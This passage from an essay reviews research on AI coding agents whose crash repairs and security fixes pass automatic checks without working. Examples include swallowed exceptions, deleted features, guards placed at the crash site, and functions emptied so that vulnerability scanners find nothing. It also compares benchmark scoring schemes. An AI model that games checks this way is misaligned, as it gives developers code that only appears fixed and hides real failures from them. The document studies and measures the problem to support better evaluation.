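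The largest count from real projects is in *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which covers 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) in 6,299 GitHub repositories. Each commit carried the mark of one of five AI assistants. The researchers ran code-checking tools on each changed file before and after the commit, and attributed to the AI any new issue on a line it had changed. Broad exception handling was the most frequent issue, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5% of all issues and 14.9% of those in Python.

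In one case, Claude Code wrapped the loading of a data file in a bare `except: pass` in ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages. Somebody fixed it within hours. Liu and colleagues had no human-written commits for comparison, so their figures can't show whether people do this less often. A broad handler can also log the error and raise it again instead of hiding it.

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) compared 955 files from AI-attributed code changes with 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. A scanner Parris built to detect concealed failures found 263 exception-handling problems in the AI files and 185 in the human ones, a ratio of about 1.4. An earlier pilot, with 300 files on each side and a different set of human files, found 61 and 43 such problems, which is the same ratio. High-severity findings of all kinds came to 0.435 per AI file and 0.242 per human file.

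But the two sides were nearly level on the two checks closest to default values: scattered fallbacks (33 against 35) and return values that don't distinguish absence from failure (30 against 32). So the excess lies in swallowed exceptions, and the data don't show that models invent default values more often than people do. A single author also wrote the scanner and designed its rules around the hypothesis under test, and the matching didn't account for what the files were for. I take the direction of the exception-handling result seriously but treat its size as provisional.

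Tests seldom run this kind of error-handling code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured whether projects' tests run the lines that AI agents add. The tests missed 81.0% of the lines inside try-catch blocks in Python and 86.0% in Java, although the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. By comparison, they missed 16.1% of assignment statements in Java. A passing test suite is therefore weak evidence about what such code does after an error.

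Tests can miss a bad error handler even when they cover the error. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) describes a case from nushell, a command shell written in Rust. The human developers made the compiler check that a `break` statement is inside a loop, with an exemption for one known false alarm. An agent replaced this check with code that broadly suppressed errors. The tests still passed because a fallback elsewhere happened to catch the error.

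It is less clear why models write such code. Parris proposes that training on human feedback penalises crashes more than wrong results, so models learn to avoid visible failure. This fits the complaints, but Parris leaves the obvious experiment, comparing a model before and after such training, to future work. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025), which also found generic exceptions to be a frequent flaw across the models it covered, offers another explanation. To write a specific handler, a model needs to know which errors the rest of the codebase can raise, but it is often given only the nearby code. Both explanations may be true.

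### Whether a crash is better than a wrong answer

Long before models wrote code, programmers disagreed about whether a program should continue after an error. The *fail-fast* view is that it should stop at the first sign of a fault. A crash is visible, so somebody will look for the cause, and a stopped program can't spread bad data. An invoicing program that crashes on a missing price sends no invoices, whereas one that substitutes 0 may send thousands of wrong ones before anybody complains.

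A crash also carries information. Vendetect, a Trail of Bits tool that looks for code copied between two repositories, once crashed with an error trace on a user's machine. Claude attributed the crash to a recursive function and rewrote that function. Vendetect then stopped crashing, but its output was empty. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, which macOS doesn't distinguish by default. Git had reported an error and Vendetect had passed it on, so the original crash accurately reported a problem with the input.

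The best-known argument for letting a program continue after a memory error comes from Rinard, Cadar and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing*. They built a C compiler that adds checks to a program's memory accesses. If the program tries to access memory outside a buffer, the compiled code discards writes, supplies invented values for reads, and keeps running.

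Midnight Commander, a file manager, had a loop that could run past the end of a buffer while searching for a slash. If the values invented for those out-of-bounds reads never included a slash, the loop would never halt. The compiler therefore supplies the small integers in turn, with extra zeros and ones, so that one of them may end the loop. Such a compiler can remove memory errors from a C program without anyone knowing what the program is for, but this also means it can't check whether the results are still right.

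They were mostly right or harmlessly wrong for the five programs in the experiment. Pine, a mail reader, had a buffer that was too short for certain sender names. A version that stopped at the first memory error would not open a mailbox containing such a message. The failure-oblivious version cut the name short in the message list, where the cut was invisible, and showed it in full when the user opened the message. Sendmail, a mail server, committed a memory error every time it checked for mail, so the version that stopped at errors could not run at all. When the Apache web server was under attack, the failure-oblivious version handled about 5.7 times as many requests as the version that stopped at errors, which had to keep replacing terminated processes.

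These programs survived because the bad data did not spread far. When Mutt, another mail reader, cut a folder name short, the mail server replied that no such folder existed, and Mutt already had code to handle that reply. Servers treat each request mostly separately, so a mistake in one seldom affects the next. Rinard and colleagues expected their method to suit numerical programs less well, because a single error can spread through much of the computation. They also thought it a poor fit for development, when someone is available to fix the fault, and worried that programmers who relied on it would take less care.

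*Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revives the idea in a more ambitious form, using coding agents that inspect a Python program when it crashes and write code to repair its state so that it can continue. The agents were tested on 265 errors from 18 real projects. With the best combination, Codex with GPT-5.6-Terra, the program ran to completion in 38.11% of cases but passed the relevant test in only 28.68%, so about a quarter of the runs that finished failed the test.

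A run that passed the test could still have unwanted side effects. One agent got past a truncated image by turning on a global option in Pillow, an image library, and that option also disabled some later checks on other images. A safety filter flagged 17.4% of the passing runs across all agents for possible side effects like this. The filter raises many false alarms, so the true share may be much lower.

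The same work contains a good argument against crashing. In older versions of vLLM, software that serves language models to many users, one malformed image could crash the whole server and end every request in progress. The server should instead return an error for that request and continue with the others, which avoids both a crash and a wrong answer. The correct version of `total_cents` does the same when it returns `Err` for "abc". Returning an error is usually the best choice when the programmer has foreseen the problem.

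Restarting after an unforeseen error is often less disruptive than it sounds. Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004) observed in *Microreboot* that rebooting fixes a significant fraction of failures in large internet systems, even when nobody knows the cause. Because a full reboot can itself cause an outage, they proposed restarting only small parts of a system and keeping its data separate. Crashing is much less of a disadvantage when it takes down only one small component for a moment.

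The choice between stopping and continuing therefore depends on how far a wrong value can spread before something catches it, and on how much harm stopping does. A mail reader should continue, because a shortened name in a list of messages does little harm and a mail reader that won't open is useless. Stopping is better when a program adds up money, since one invented amount changes the total, the total looks like any other number, and the caller may pay it out. Stopping also does little harm while a developer is still writing the function and can look at the offending line.

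A grade based only on generic checks doesn't reflect these differences. The first draft of `total_cents` fails because it panics on "abc", while the program that swallows the error passes, even though the panic would have led a developer straight to the bad line.

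## Crash repairs by AI agents that lose the program's behaviour

Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to repair the first draft of `total_cents` and gives it the input line "abc" and the panic message. The obvious way to grade the repair is to run it on "abc" again. The correct version passes because it returns an error. The error-swallowing program and the constant program also pass, because both return `Ok(0)`.

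Crash repair on real software works in much the same way. A fuzzer finds a crash, and an agent receives the sanitizer's report and the *PoC (proof-of-concept) input* that triggers the crash. The repair counts as a success if the program no longer crashes on that input. This generic grade is weak because it covers only one input.

Crash repair is a good task for measuring how much crash-only checks miss. The program already worked on most inputs before the repair, and its developers have often fixed the same crash themselves. A researcher can therefore run the agent's version alongside a working one and count the differences in behaviour.

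### Passing by deletion

GenProg, a repair system that predates AI coding agents, tried edits to a program until one passed the program's tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined its patches for 105 defects and found correct patches for only 2. Of the 110 patches that gave the right outputs on the tests, 104 amounted to a single deletion, made by removing a line or block of code or by inserting an early `return` or `exit`.

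Other patches gave wrong outputs. Some of the tests checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal for success, so a program that stopped without reporting an error could pass. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that only removes functionality. It found correct patches for 3 defects, one more than GenProg. When they reran GenProg with stricter tests on the defects it had patched wrongly, it produced no patches.

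Today's agents understand far more of the code they edit, and their bad repairs are often harder to recognise.

### A guard in the wrong place

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair to mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. Mruby's compiler translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, and its virtual machine carries them out. Both must use the same convention for passing arguments to a function. With up to 14 arguments, each gets its own slot. The compiler must pack 15 or more into an array and pass the array instead.

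In some assignments, a keyword argument and the value to be assigned take up two more slots, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments. One condition in the compiler used 14 instead, so with exactly 13 ordinary arguments the compiler left 15 values unpacked. The virtual machine treats a count of 15 as a packed array, so it used a plain value as the array's address and read outside the permitted memory.

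The crash and its cause are in different components. NVD's *CVE-2022-1276 Detail*, the US government's record of the vulnerability, places the bad read in `mrb_get_args`, a virtual machine function. According to OSV's *CVE-2022-1276*, the developers fixed the vulnerability by changing `gen_assignment`, a compiler function.

The agent added a check to the virtual machine, just before the point of the crash, that the first argument is an array. It did not change the compiler. The proof-of-concept input no longer crashed the program, but the arguments still arrived unpacked. Similar assignments to arrays went through other code without the check and still read outside the permitted memory. If the first argument was an array, it passed the check, and the virtual machine treated its contents as the whole argument list. The method then computed a result from the wrong arguments and returned it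 without an error.

That silent failure already existed before the repair. But the agent removed the crash that would have led a developer to it.

### What expert reviewers found

From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which AI systems had to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on projects with 63 known vulnerabilities, most of which the organisers had written for the final. The organisers checked the patches by hand afterwards, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), so a patch that stopped the crash and passed the tests could still count as wrong.

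Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the competition's results and found that 6 of the 37 counted patches from the winner, Team Atlanta, were wrong (16%), as were 21% of those from the runner-up, Trail of Bits. Outside the competition, they also gave the 63 vulnerabilities to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running a model from early 2025. It produced 53 patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, but two experts read them and rejected 20 (38%). A simpler agent got 26 of 57 patches wrong (46%).

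Shen and colleagues cite this work for a range of 16% to 38%. The two ends of the range measure slightly different things, because the competition also tested each patch on crash inputs that other teams had found. Some of Team Atlanta's six wrong patches may have failed on those inputs rather than in the manual review.

Several of the rejected patches resemble the forms of crash-avoiding code described earlier. Agents often responded to an endless loop by limiting the number of passes without fixing the cause. A patch to an image library gave wrong colours at the edges. Another, to a library that unpacks archives, rewrote relative links between files as absolute ones, when it only needed to check that they didn't lead outside the target folder. A cruder patch in Java can stop a crash by wrapping the program's entry point in a broad `catch(Exception)`. Team Atlanta lists this as a problematic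 patch that its own agents avoid.

Newer agents did better on the same 63 vulnerabilities. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers ten combinations of agent and model, all current in February 2026. The best combination repaired about 45 of the 63 correctly, up from 33 for Claude Code a year earlier. But 20% to 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong, depending on the combination.

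The reviewers sorted the 145 wrong patches by what was wrong with them, listing some under several headings. The largest group, with 55 entries, changed or broke the program's normal behaviour. For example, several agents correctly added a null-pointer check but also added an early return that skipped the processing after it. Another 38 entries treated the symptom rather than the cause of the crash, and 28 had a guard that was too weak.

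*CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a similar rate for the repair tool of the same name. In an audit of the tool's 51 patches that passed the automatic checks, 17 broke the program's intended behaviour.

All these counts depend on experts reading patches one at a time. Zhang and colleagues needed a person-week of review for each of the two agents they tested.

### How PatchBench grades a repair

Shen and colleagues set out to automate most of that review. They began with SEC-bench, an existing set of 300 repair tasks in which a task counts as solved if the PoC input no longer crashes the program. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of them.

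They had two reasons to distrust this score. First, about a quarter of the patches from three agents closely matched the developers' fixes, which suggests that the models had memorised those fixes during training. Second, 81% of Codex's patches changed a function on the *crash stack*, the list of functions that were active when the program crashed. Even for bugs that the developers had fixed outside the crash stack, 64% of Codex's patches changed a function on it.

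The researchers' own benchmark, PatchBench, has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. Each starts from an old vulnerability whose fix lay outside the crash stack. The researchers moved the vulnerability into a newer version of the project and rewrote the code around it so that a remembered patch would no longer fit. They then wrote a correct repair by hand. The repaired program is the *reference program*, whose outputs are treated as correct.

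Two fuzzers, each run for ten minutes, generate the test inputs. The first generates inputs that follow the PoC input's path through the program up to some branch and then diverge. These include many variants of the crash, as well as harmless inputs that run through the code a repair is likely to change. The second is an ordinary fuzzer that explores the rest of the program. For a typical vulnerability, the first added 33 new crashing inputs and the second only 4.

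With V for the vulnerable program, R for the reference program and A for the agent's version, the conditions are:

```
Crashing inputs:  V(x) gives the reported crash, R(x) does not.
Benign inputs:    neither V(x) nor R(x) gives a sanitizer error.

Security:  A(x) gives no sanitizer error on any crashing input.
Semantic:  on every benign input, A(x) gives no sanitizer error
           and has the same output as R(x);
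           A also passes every unit test that R passes.
```

An agent solves a task if its repair meets both conditions. To compare outputs, the researchers modified each fuzz test to record what the program produced, such as decoded values, parsed objects or files. They ran the reference program three times and dropped any input that gave varying outputs. AutoPatchBench, an earlier benchmark from Meta, compares the internal state of functions instead, so it can reject a good repair that produces the same output through different internal states.

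These conditions would catch most of the useless versions of `total_cents`, with the first draft as V and the correct version as R. The benign inputs would be lists of valid amounts whose sum fits in 64 bits. The constant program would fail on "250" and "100", and the over-rejecting program would fail on any five-digit amount. The early-return program would fail only if the fuzzers produced a list of more than 1,000 lines.

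The error-swallowing program would pass on every generated input. It differs from the correct version only on lists with a malformed line, and every such list crashes the first draft. These lists therefore count as crashing inputs, for which the security condition requires only that no error occurs. Shen and colleagues chose this rule because a good repair may either reject such an input or handle it properly. But the rule also accepts a made-up answer, unless one of the project's unit tests covers the case.

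### How many repairs survive

The researchers tested 11 combinations of agent and model, including the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge. On average, 83.1% of repairs stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45.3% of tasks. The table shows five of the combinations. OpenHands is an open-source coding agent, and Atlantis is Team Atlanta's system.

| Agent | Stops original crash | Stops all crashing inputs | Solves task |
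|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

For Codex, 207 repairs stopped the original crash, 174 of them prevented crashes on every crashing input, and 126 of those also met the semantic condition. A generic check with more crashing inputs would therefore have exposed 33 of the 81 bad repairs. The other 48 failed only when the researchers tested benign inputs and ran unit tests.

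The generic grade also misranks agents. OpenHands with GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but solved slightly fewer tasks.

The benign inputs allow the most direct comparison between a generic check and a check of behaviour, because both checks use the same inputs. On average, 95.7% of repairs caused no sanitizer error on any benign input, but only 75.5% matched the reference program's output on all of them. At least one repair in five therefore caused no sanitizer error on any benign input but gave a different output from the reference program on some. The unit test pass rate was 79.9%, similar to the 75.5% match rate.

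When a repaired program gives a different output, the repair may have lost some of the program's behaviour, or the vulnerable program may already have been giving wrong results, as mruby was, and the agent may have left them in place. The pass rates don't separate the two cases.

The prompt told the agents to fix the root cause and keep the program functionally correct. But the two commands it gave them for checking a repair only compiled the program and replayed the PoC input, so this feedback amounted to the generic grade. When the researchers raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex improved only from 59.2% to 61.5%. There were 67 tasks that none of the 11 combinations solved. Newer models released since then may do better.

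### Deletions, narrow guards and wrong outputs

Shen and colleagues also read repairs that stopped the original crash but failed a later check. They found four patterns, not all of which make a program useless.

The most common type of bad repair was a guard that was too narrow. It accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 bad repairs, 47 of Claude Code's 87 and 39 of the 72 by OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before the point where it overflowed, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values into different arrays. A library with such a repair may work as well as before, but it is still vulnerable, so this is a security failure rather than a loss of function.

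Other agents stopped the crash by editing the wrong part of the program, which left the wrong results in place or introduced new ones. Assimp, a library that reads 3D models, had a loop that sometimes skipped a face of the model without advancing its counter, which led to an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which removed the overflow but changed the number of faces the library returned and their layout. A program using the result would receive the wrong geometry and no error.

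Deletion comes closest to the constant program. One of the vulnerabilities in PatchBench was in nDPI, a library that identifies the applications behind network traffic. For connections encrypted with TLS, nDPI also extracts details that are visible from outside. A sample record published by its developer, ntop, includes the TLS version and the server names on the certificate. The vulnerability was an overflow in the code that copies such details, and Buttercup, the system from Trail of Bits, deleted the entire block that extracts them.

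This stopped the crash by preventing the dangerous copies, but it also removed a feature that people install the library for. A network administrator who relied on those details to see where encrypted traffic was going would find them missing, with no crash to indicate the cause. The repair resembles removing the loop from `total_cents`.

Deleting code can also be the right repair. If a program frees the same block of memory twice, the fix is to remove the second call to `free`. Shen and colleagues don't report how many repairs were harmful deletions, so the benchmark can't show whether agents still delete code as readily as GenProg did.

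The remaining pattern is a guard so broad that it rejects valid inputs along with the dangerous ones, as the over-rejecting program does. It was less common because agents usually made their guards too narrow.

### What the output check adds

Comparing outputs takes extra work because someone has to adapt the fuzz tests to record them. To measure the effect of the output check, the researchers dropped it and kept all the others. The share of tasks counted as solved rose by 8.1 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 4.7 points for RoboDuck, another system from the AI Cyber Challenge, to 11.3 for OpenHands with GPT-5.

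This is much less than the 24.5% of repairs that failed the output check, because most of those failed another check too. Good unit tests and a varied set of crashing inputs would already catch many of them.

Eighteen of Codex's repairs failed only the output check. The researchers read all 18 and found no false alarms. In 15, Codex had edited the wrong part of the program, and in the other 3 its guard was too broad. None of the 18 deleted a needed feature, so at least one other check must have caught any failed repair that did. This suggests that existing tests catch a missing feature more reliably than a slightly wrong result.

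In a manual review, 7.1% of the Codex repairs and 6.8% of the Atlantis repairs that had passed every check were found to leave part of the crash's cause in place and to change the program's state in ways that none of the test inputs exercised. Excluding these repairs would lower Codex's score from 59.2% to about 55%.

### How hard the tasks are

The main limit of these results is the choice of tasks. Shen and colleagues kept only vulnerabilities whose fix lay outside the crash stack. They also required limited overlap between the functions active when the program first reached the faulty code and those active at the crash. An agent therefore can't find where to make the fix by reading the crash report, which makes the tasks harder than average. In SEC-bench, which has no such filter, 92 of the 300 tasks had a fix outside the crash stack.

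Two other sets of results show lower repair rates when the crash occurs away from the code that needs fixing. The repair system in *Prism* (2026) fixed 77 of 92 vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge. It fixed 13 of the 21 (62%) where the code that needed fixing did not appear in the stack trace, and 64 of the other 71 (90%). In OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results*, three agents repaired between 86% and 87% of vulnerabilities overall, but the rate was 81% where the top line of the crash stack did not match the code that needed fixing.

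OpenSSF required a repair to withstand variants of the crash and pass the project's functional tests, but it did not compare the repaired program's outputs with those of a reference program. So part of the gap between its 86% and PatchBench's 45% may come from its more lenient grading rather than its easier tasks.

So the PatchBench average is a poor estimate of how often agents fail at ordinary crash repair. But agents also get ordinary repairs wrong. The 63 vulnerabilities in the AI Cyber Challenge weren't chosen for needing a fix far from the crash, and about half needed only simple repairs, such as a bounds check next to the overflow. On this set, the best combination in Team Atlanta's review still produced about one wrong patch for every four correct ones.

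## Security scores for code that no longer works

When an agent repairs a crash, researchers can compare the repaired program with the original, which mostly worked. When a model writes a new function, there is no earlier version to compare it with, and researchers often check its safety with a vulnerability scanner. The scanner doesn't test whether the function does its job, so, like a crash check, it passes a function that does nothing.

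### What a scan can and cannot find

A *vulnerability scanner* searches source code, usually without running it, for patterns that tend to cause security holes. Many of its rules refer to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of such mistakes. This Python function contains one of them:

```python
def list_files(folder):
    return os.popen("ls " + folder).read()
```

The function puts the folder name into a command for the operating system. If a visitor to a website enters `photos; rm -rf ~` as the folder, the system lists the photos and then deletes the home directory. This weakness is called *command injection*, and a scanner with the right rule will flag the second line. If a model replaces that line with `return ""`, the warning disappears, but the function no longer lists any files.

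A proof of memory safety would not rule out command injection, because command injection is not a memory error. But the proof does cover every input, while a clean scan means only that none of the scanner's rules matched. A scanner misses vulnerabilities it has no rule for, and it sometimes flags harmless code.

Security scanners can miss most of the vulnerable programs they check. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) checked a sample of model-written programs by hand and classified 21 as vulnerable and 21 as clean. Of the 21 vulnerable programs, CodeQL found 2, Bandit found 3 and Bearer found 9. Bearer also flagged 6 of the clean ones. Two language models used as scanners missed almost no vulnerable programs, but one flagged all 42 programs and the other 38.

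Some findings also depend on what the program is for. Dai and colleagues fault CodeQL for not flagging a function that runs a user's shell script without checking it for malicious commands, but the task was to run that script. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on who can choose the script, and the function's code doesn't show that.

### Running tests on the scanned code

Researchers have proposed several techniques for making models write safer code. They usually measured security on one set of tasks and whether the code worked on another. Dai and colleagues instead scanned and tested the same programs, using four techniques:

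- SVEN adds trained vectors to the model's input that steer it towards secure code.
- SafeCoder trains the model further on secure and insecure examples.
- CodeGuard+, by Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, leaves the model unchanged but controls how it picks each next piece of text. It forces in certain phrases, such as the name of a safe function, and blocks others.
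- PromSec scans the model's code with Bandit, repairs it with a second neural network, has the model turn the repaired code into a new prompt, and starts again. The loop stops when the scanner finds nothing, which an empty function achieves at once.

The tasks came from two Python datasets. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks with an average of 5.6 test cases each. SecCodePLT has 1,201 tasks with reference solutions. Dai and colleagues had a language model write inputs for these tasks and ran the reference solutions to get the expected outputs, which gave them about 7.5 test cases per task. They used three scanners, CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit, and counted a program as secure in their joint scores only if none flagged it.

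Their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo with PromSec on BigCodeBench are typical. The share of programs without a Bearer finding rose from 64.5% to 73.3%, and the share without a Bandit finding rose from 75.4% to 84.7%. But the share of programs that passed all their tests fell from 50.8% to 31.7%.

In one of their examples, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a small open model, had to write a function that creates files of random numbers. Its first version passed every test but used outside input in file paths without checking it, so an attacker could have reached restricted folders. With CodeGuard+, the model wrote only the imports and the function header. No scanner rule matches this code, so it counts as secure.

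Fu and colleagues had already found a similar case with SVEN. When they asked a model to complete a function that checks whether a web address responds, it wrote only comments.

To find out how common this is, Dai and colleagues looked at the 146 BigCodeBench programs by DeepSeek-Coder that worked but that a scanner had flagged. They read every case in which a technique had made such a program secure but stopped it from working. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

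| Technique | Working code became secure but broken | Removed code | Nonsense | Ignored the task | Scanners missed a hole | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 (75%) | 6 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 (60%) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 21 (68%) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 (92%) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Removed code accounts for 143 of the 183 cases. The nonsense output includes the word "task" repeated over and over. In eight cases the code had a vulnerability that all three scanners missed.

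The techniques also broke working programs that had no findings. Between 28% (SafeCoder) and 70% (PromSec) of such programs from DeepSeek-Coder stopped working but still had no findings. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since a model that writes the same function twice can do worse the second time, but chance is a poor explanation for the 143 removals.

With CodeGuard+, 80% of the insecure but working BigCodeBench programs by StarCoder, a very small model, became secure but broken. This is the study's most dramatic figure, but it deserves less weight because the group's other percentages, 40% and 0%, suggest that the group contained only about five programs.

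### Why two averages hide the loss

Suppose a technique produces 100 programs, of which 80 are secure and 60 work. Those two numbers don't tell a reader how many are both. Here are two possibilities:

| | Secure and working | Secure but broken | Insecure but working | Insecure and broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique A | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Technique B | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

Both techniques score 80% for security and 60% for function. But out of 100 programs each, A produces 60 that are both secure and functional, and B produces only 40. B also produces 40 programs that are secure but broken, twice as many as A.

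These two cases are the extremes. Write s for the share of secure programs, f for the share that work and j for the share that are both. Every program counted in j is also counted in s and in f, so j can't exceed the smaller of the two. For the lower limit, count the failures. A share 1 − s is insecure and a share 1 − f is broken, so at most (1 − s) + (1 − f) of the programs fail in at least one way. The rest, at least s + f − 1, are both secure and working. A share can't be negative, which gives:

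```
max(0, s + f − 1)  ≤  j  ≤  min(s, f)
```

If the share of programs that are secure is s = 0.8 and the share that work is f = 0.6, then the share that are both, j, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The share that are secure but broken is s − j, which lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

Even these limits hold only if both averages describe the same programs. If the security figure comes from one dataset and the function figure from another, every program in the security dataset could be broken without affecting either figure. The limits also fail when the two figures count different things. *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for two small models, 57% to 72% of prompts yielded working code and 5% to 10% of the generated programs had no Bandit findings. The formula doesn't apply to these figures because the first is a share of prompts and the second is a share of programs.

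Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on Python tasks with both scanners and unit tests. They say in their summary that 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs were non-functional, but in their results these percentages are shares of all expected outputs, including those the model never produced.

With SVEN, 46.0% of expected outputs were non-functional and CodeQL flagged 13.1%. Even if every flagged program was also non-functional, at least 32.9% of expected outputs were non-functional but passed the scan.

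| Technique | Clean CodeQL scan | Non-functional | Clean scan and non-functional, at least | Minimum as a share of clean scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 46.0% | 32.9% | 50% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 37.0% | 28.3% | 44% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 60.0% | 58.5% | 59% |

The problem is therefore worse for SVEN and SafeCoder than the summary suggests. The true shares are probably even higher, because "non-functional" here means code that doesn't execute correctly, and some of the other programs ran but failed their tests.

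Only 3.0% to 13.3% of expected outputs passed the unit tests, which checked both function and security. Tessa and colleagues also give a stricter rate, for outputs that passed every scanner as well as the tests. This rate is higher, at 7.0% to 15.5%, which is impossible if both rates count the same outputs. The exact share of working, secure outputs is therefore uncertain, but the minimums in the table don't depend on it.

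Tessa and colleagues then reversed the security advice in the prompts, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". For PromSec, the share of outputs that passed the tests for function and security fell from 13.3% to 3.1%, and 70.8% of outputs were non-functional. Judged by CodeQL scans alone, the code would have seemed slightly safer, because the share of outputs with a clean scan rose from 98.5% to 99.4%.

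### Scores that require both

The simplest remedy is to count only programs that are both secure and working. Fu and colleagues define *secure-pass@k*, which Dai and colleagues write as Secure-Pass@k, as the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task passes both the security check and all the tests. If a model makes n attempts and g of them are good, the estimate for that task is:

```
Secure-Pass@k = 1 − C(n − g, k) / C(n, k)
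```

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only bad ones. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With 2 good programs among 10 attempts, the score is 0.20 for k = 1 and about 0.78 for k = 5. The higher figure matters only to someone who can tell which of the five programs are good.

Some reported gains are much smaller by this score. Fu and colleagues applied SVEN to CodeGen, an older open model. SVEN's own security rate excludes duplicates and programs that don't compile, but includes the rest whether or not they work. By that rate, the model improved by 18 percentage points, to 71.9%. Its Secure-Pass@1 improved by only 3 points, to 29.1%.

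Fu and colleagues also define secure@k_pass, which for k = 1 is the share of working programs that are secure. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but it leaves out broken programs. A technique that broke nine out of ten programs would score 100% if the remaining one worked and was secure.

Dai and colleagues consider Secure-Pass too strict, because a program that lacks only a few simple lines may still save a developer time. Their alternative, SAFE@k, gives partial credit:

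```
SAFE@k = (1/k) × sum over k programs of  secure × (e^c − 1) / (e − 1)
```

Here `secure` is 1 if the scanners find nothing and 0 otherwise, and c is the share of test cases that the program passes. A secure program scores 1 if it passes all its tests, (e^0.5 − 1) / (e − 1) = 0.6487 / 1.7183, or about 0.38, if it passes half, and 0 if it passes none. Because of the exponential, each additional test passed adds more to the score than the one before. SAFE@k is an average over the k programs, so unlike Secure-Pass@k it doesn't rise just because the model makes more attempts.

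PromSec lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's Secure-Pass@1 score on BigCodeBench, which gives no partial credit, from 0.3219 to 0.2447, a drop of 24.0%. The model's score on SAFE@1, which does give partial credit, fell from 0.4445 to 0.3810, a drop of 14.3%. Dai and colleagues describe the SAFE@1 drop as 28%, which doesn't match their own figures.

### Whether partial credit rewards useless code

SAFE multiplies security by functionality, so the function reduced to its header scores 0 if it fails every test. But a useless program often passes some tests by luck. Suppose `total_cents` has eight tests: an empty list, a list of zeros, four ordinary lists, a malformed line and a sum that doesn't fit in 64 bits. Assume the scanners find nothing in any version.

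| Version | Tests passed | SAFE | Secure-Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 of 8 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Error-swallowing | 7 of 8 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Early-return | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |

The constant program's 0.17 is a minor flaw. The 0.81 for the error-swallowing program is worse, because the behavior that makes the program fail the eighth test is also what makes it dangerous, and the formula counts all tests equally. Neither score helps with the early-return program, but that is a weakness of the tests, since none of the eight lists has more than 1,000 lines.

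Partial credit can even reverse a comparison. On the SecCodePLT tasks, PromSec lowered GPT-4o's Secure-Pass@1 from 0.0399 to 0.0349, or from about 48 fully working and secure programs to about 42, and also lowered the share of test cases passed. Yet SAFE@1, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.1071 to 0.1228, presumably because more of the partly working programs now had clean scans.

The argument for partial credit assumes that a developer will read the program and finish it, in which case a nearly complete function has some value. If the score decides whether code is used without a developer reading it first, Secure-Pass is the better choice, because a caller can't use a partly correct result.

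### A competition that multiplied security by function

DARPA had to solve the same scoring problem for its Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, years before the AI Cyber Challenge. Fully automatic systems received programs with vulnerabilities and had to submit safer replacements. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, who helped design the scoring, noted that it is very easy to submit a perfectly secure program, namely "one that does nothing". DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* gives the same basic formula as they do:

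```
Score = Availability × Security × Evaluation
```

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two scores, one for performance and one for the share of functional tests that the replacement still passed. Both scores dropped disproportionately as performance worsened or more tests failed. Evaluation ranged from 1 to 2 and rewarded a system for proving that the original program was vulnerable.

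In the qualifying round, Security was 0 if the replacement stopped none of the organisers' own attacks, and up to 2 otherwise. A perfect replacement without a proof of vulnerability scored 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. A program that does nothing would stop every attack but score 0 × 2 × 1 = 0. If the organisers had added the three terms instead, the program that does nothing would have scored 3 out of a possible 5, and the perfect replacement 4.

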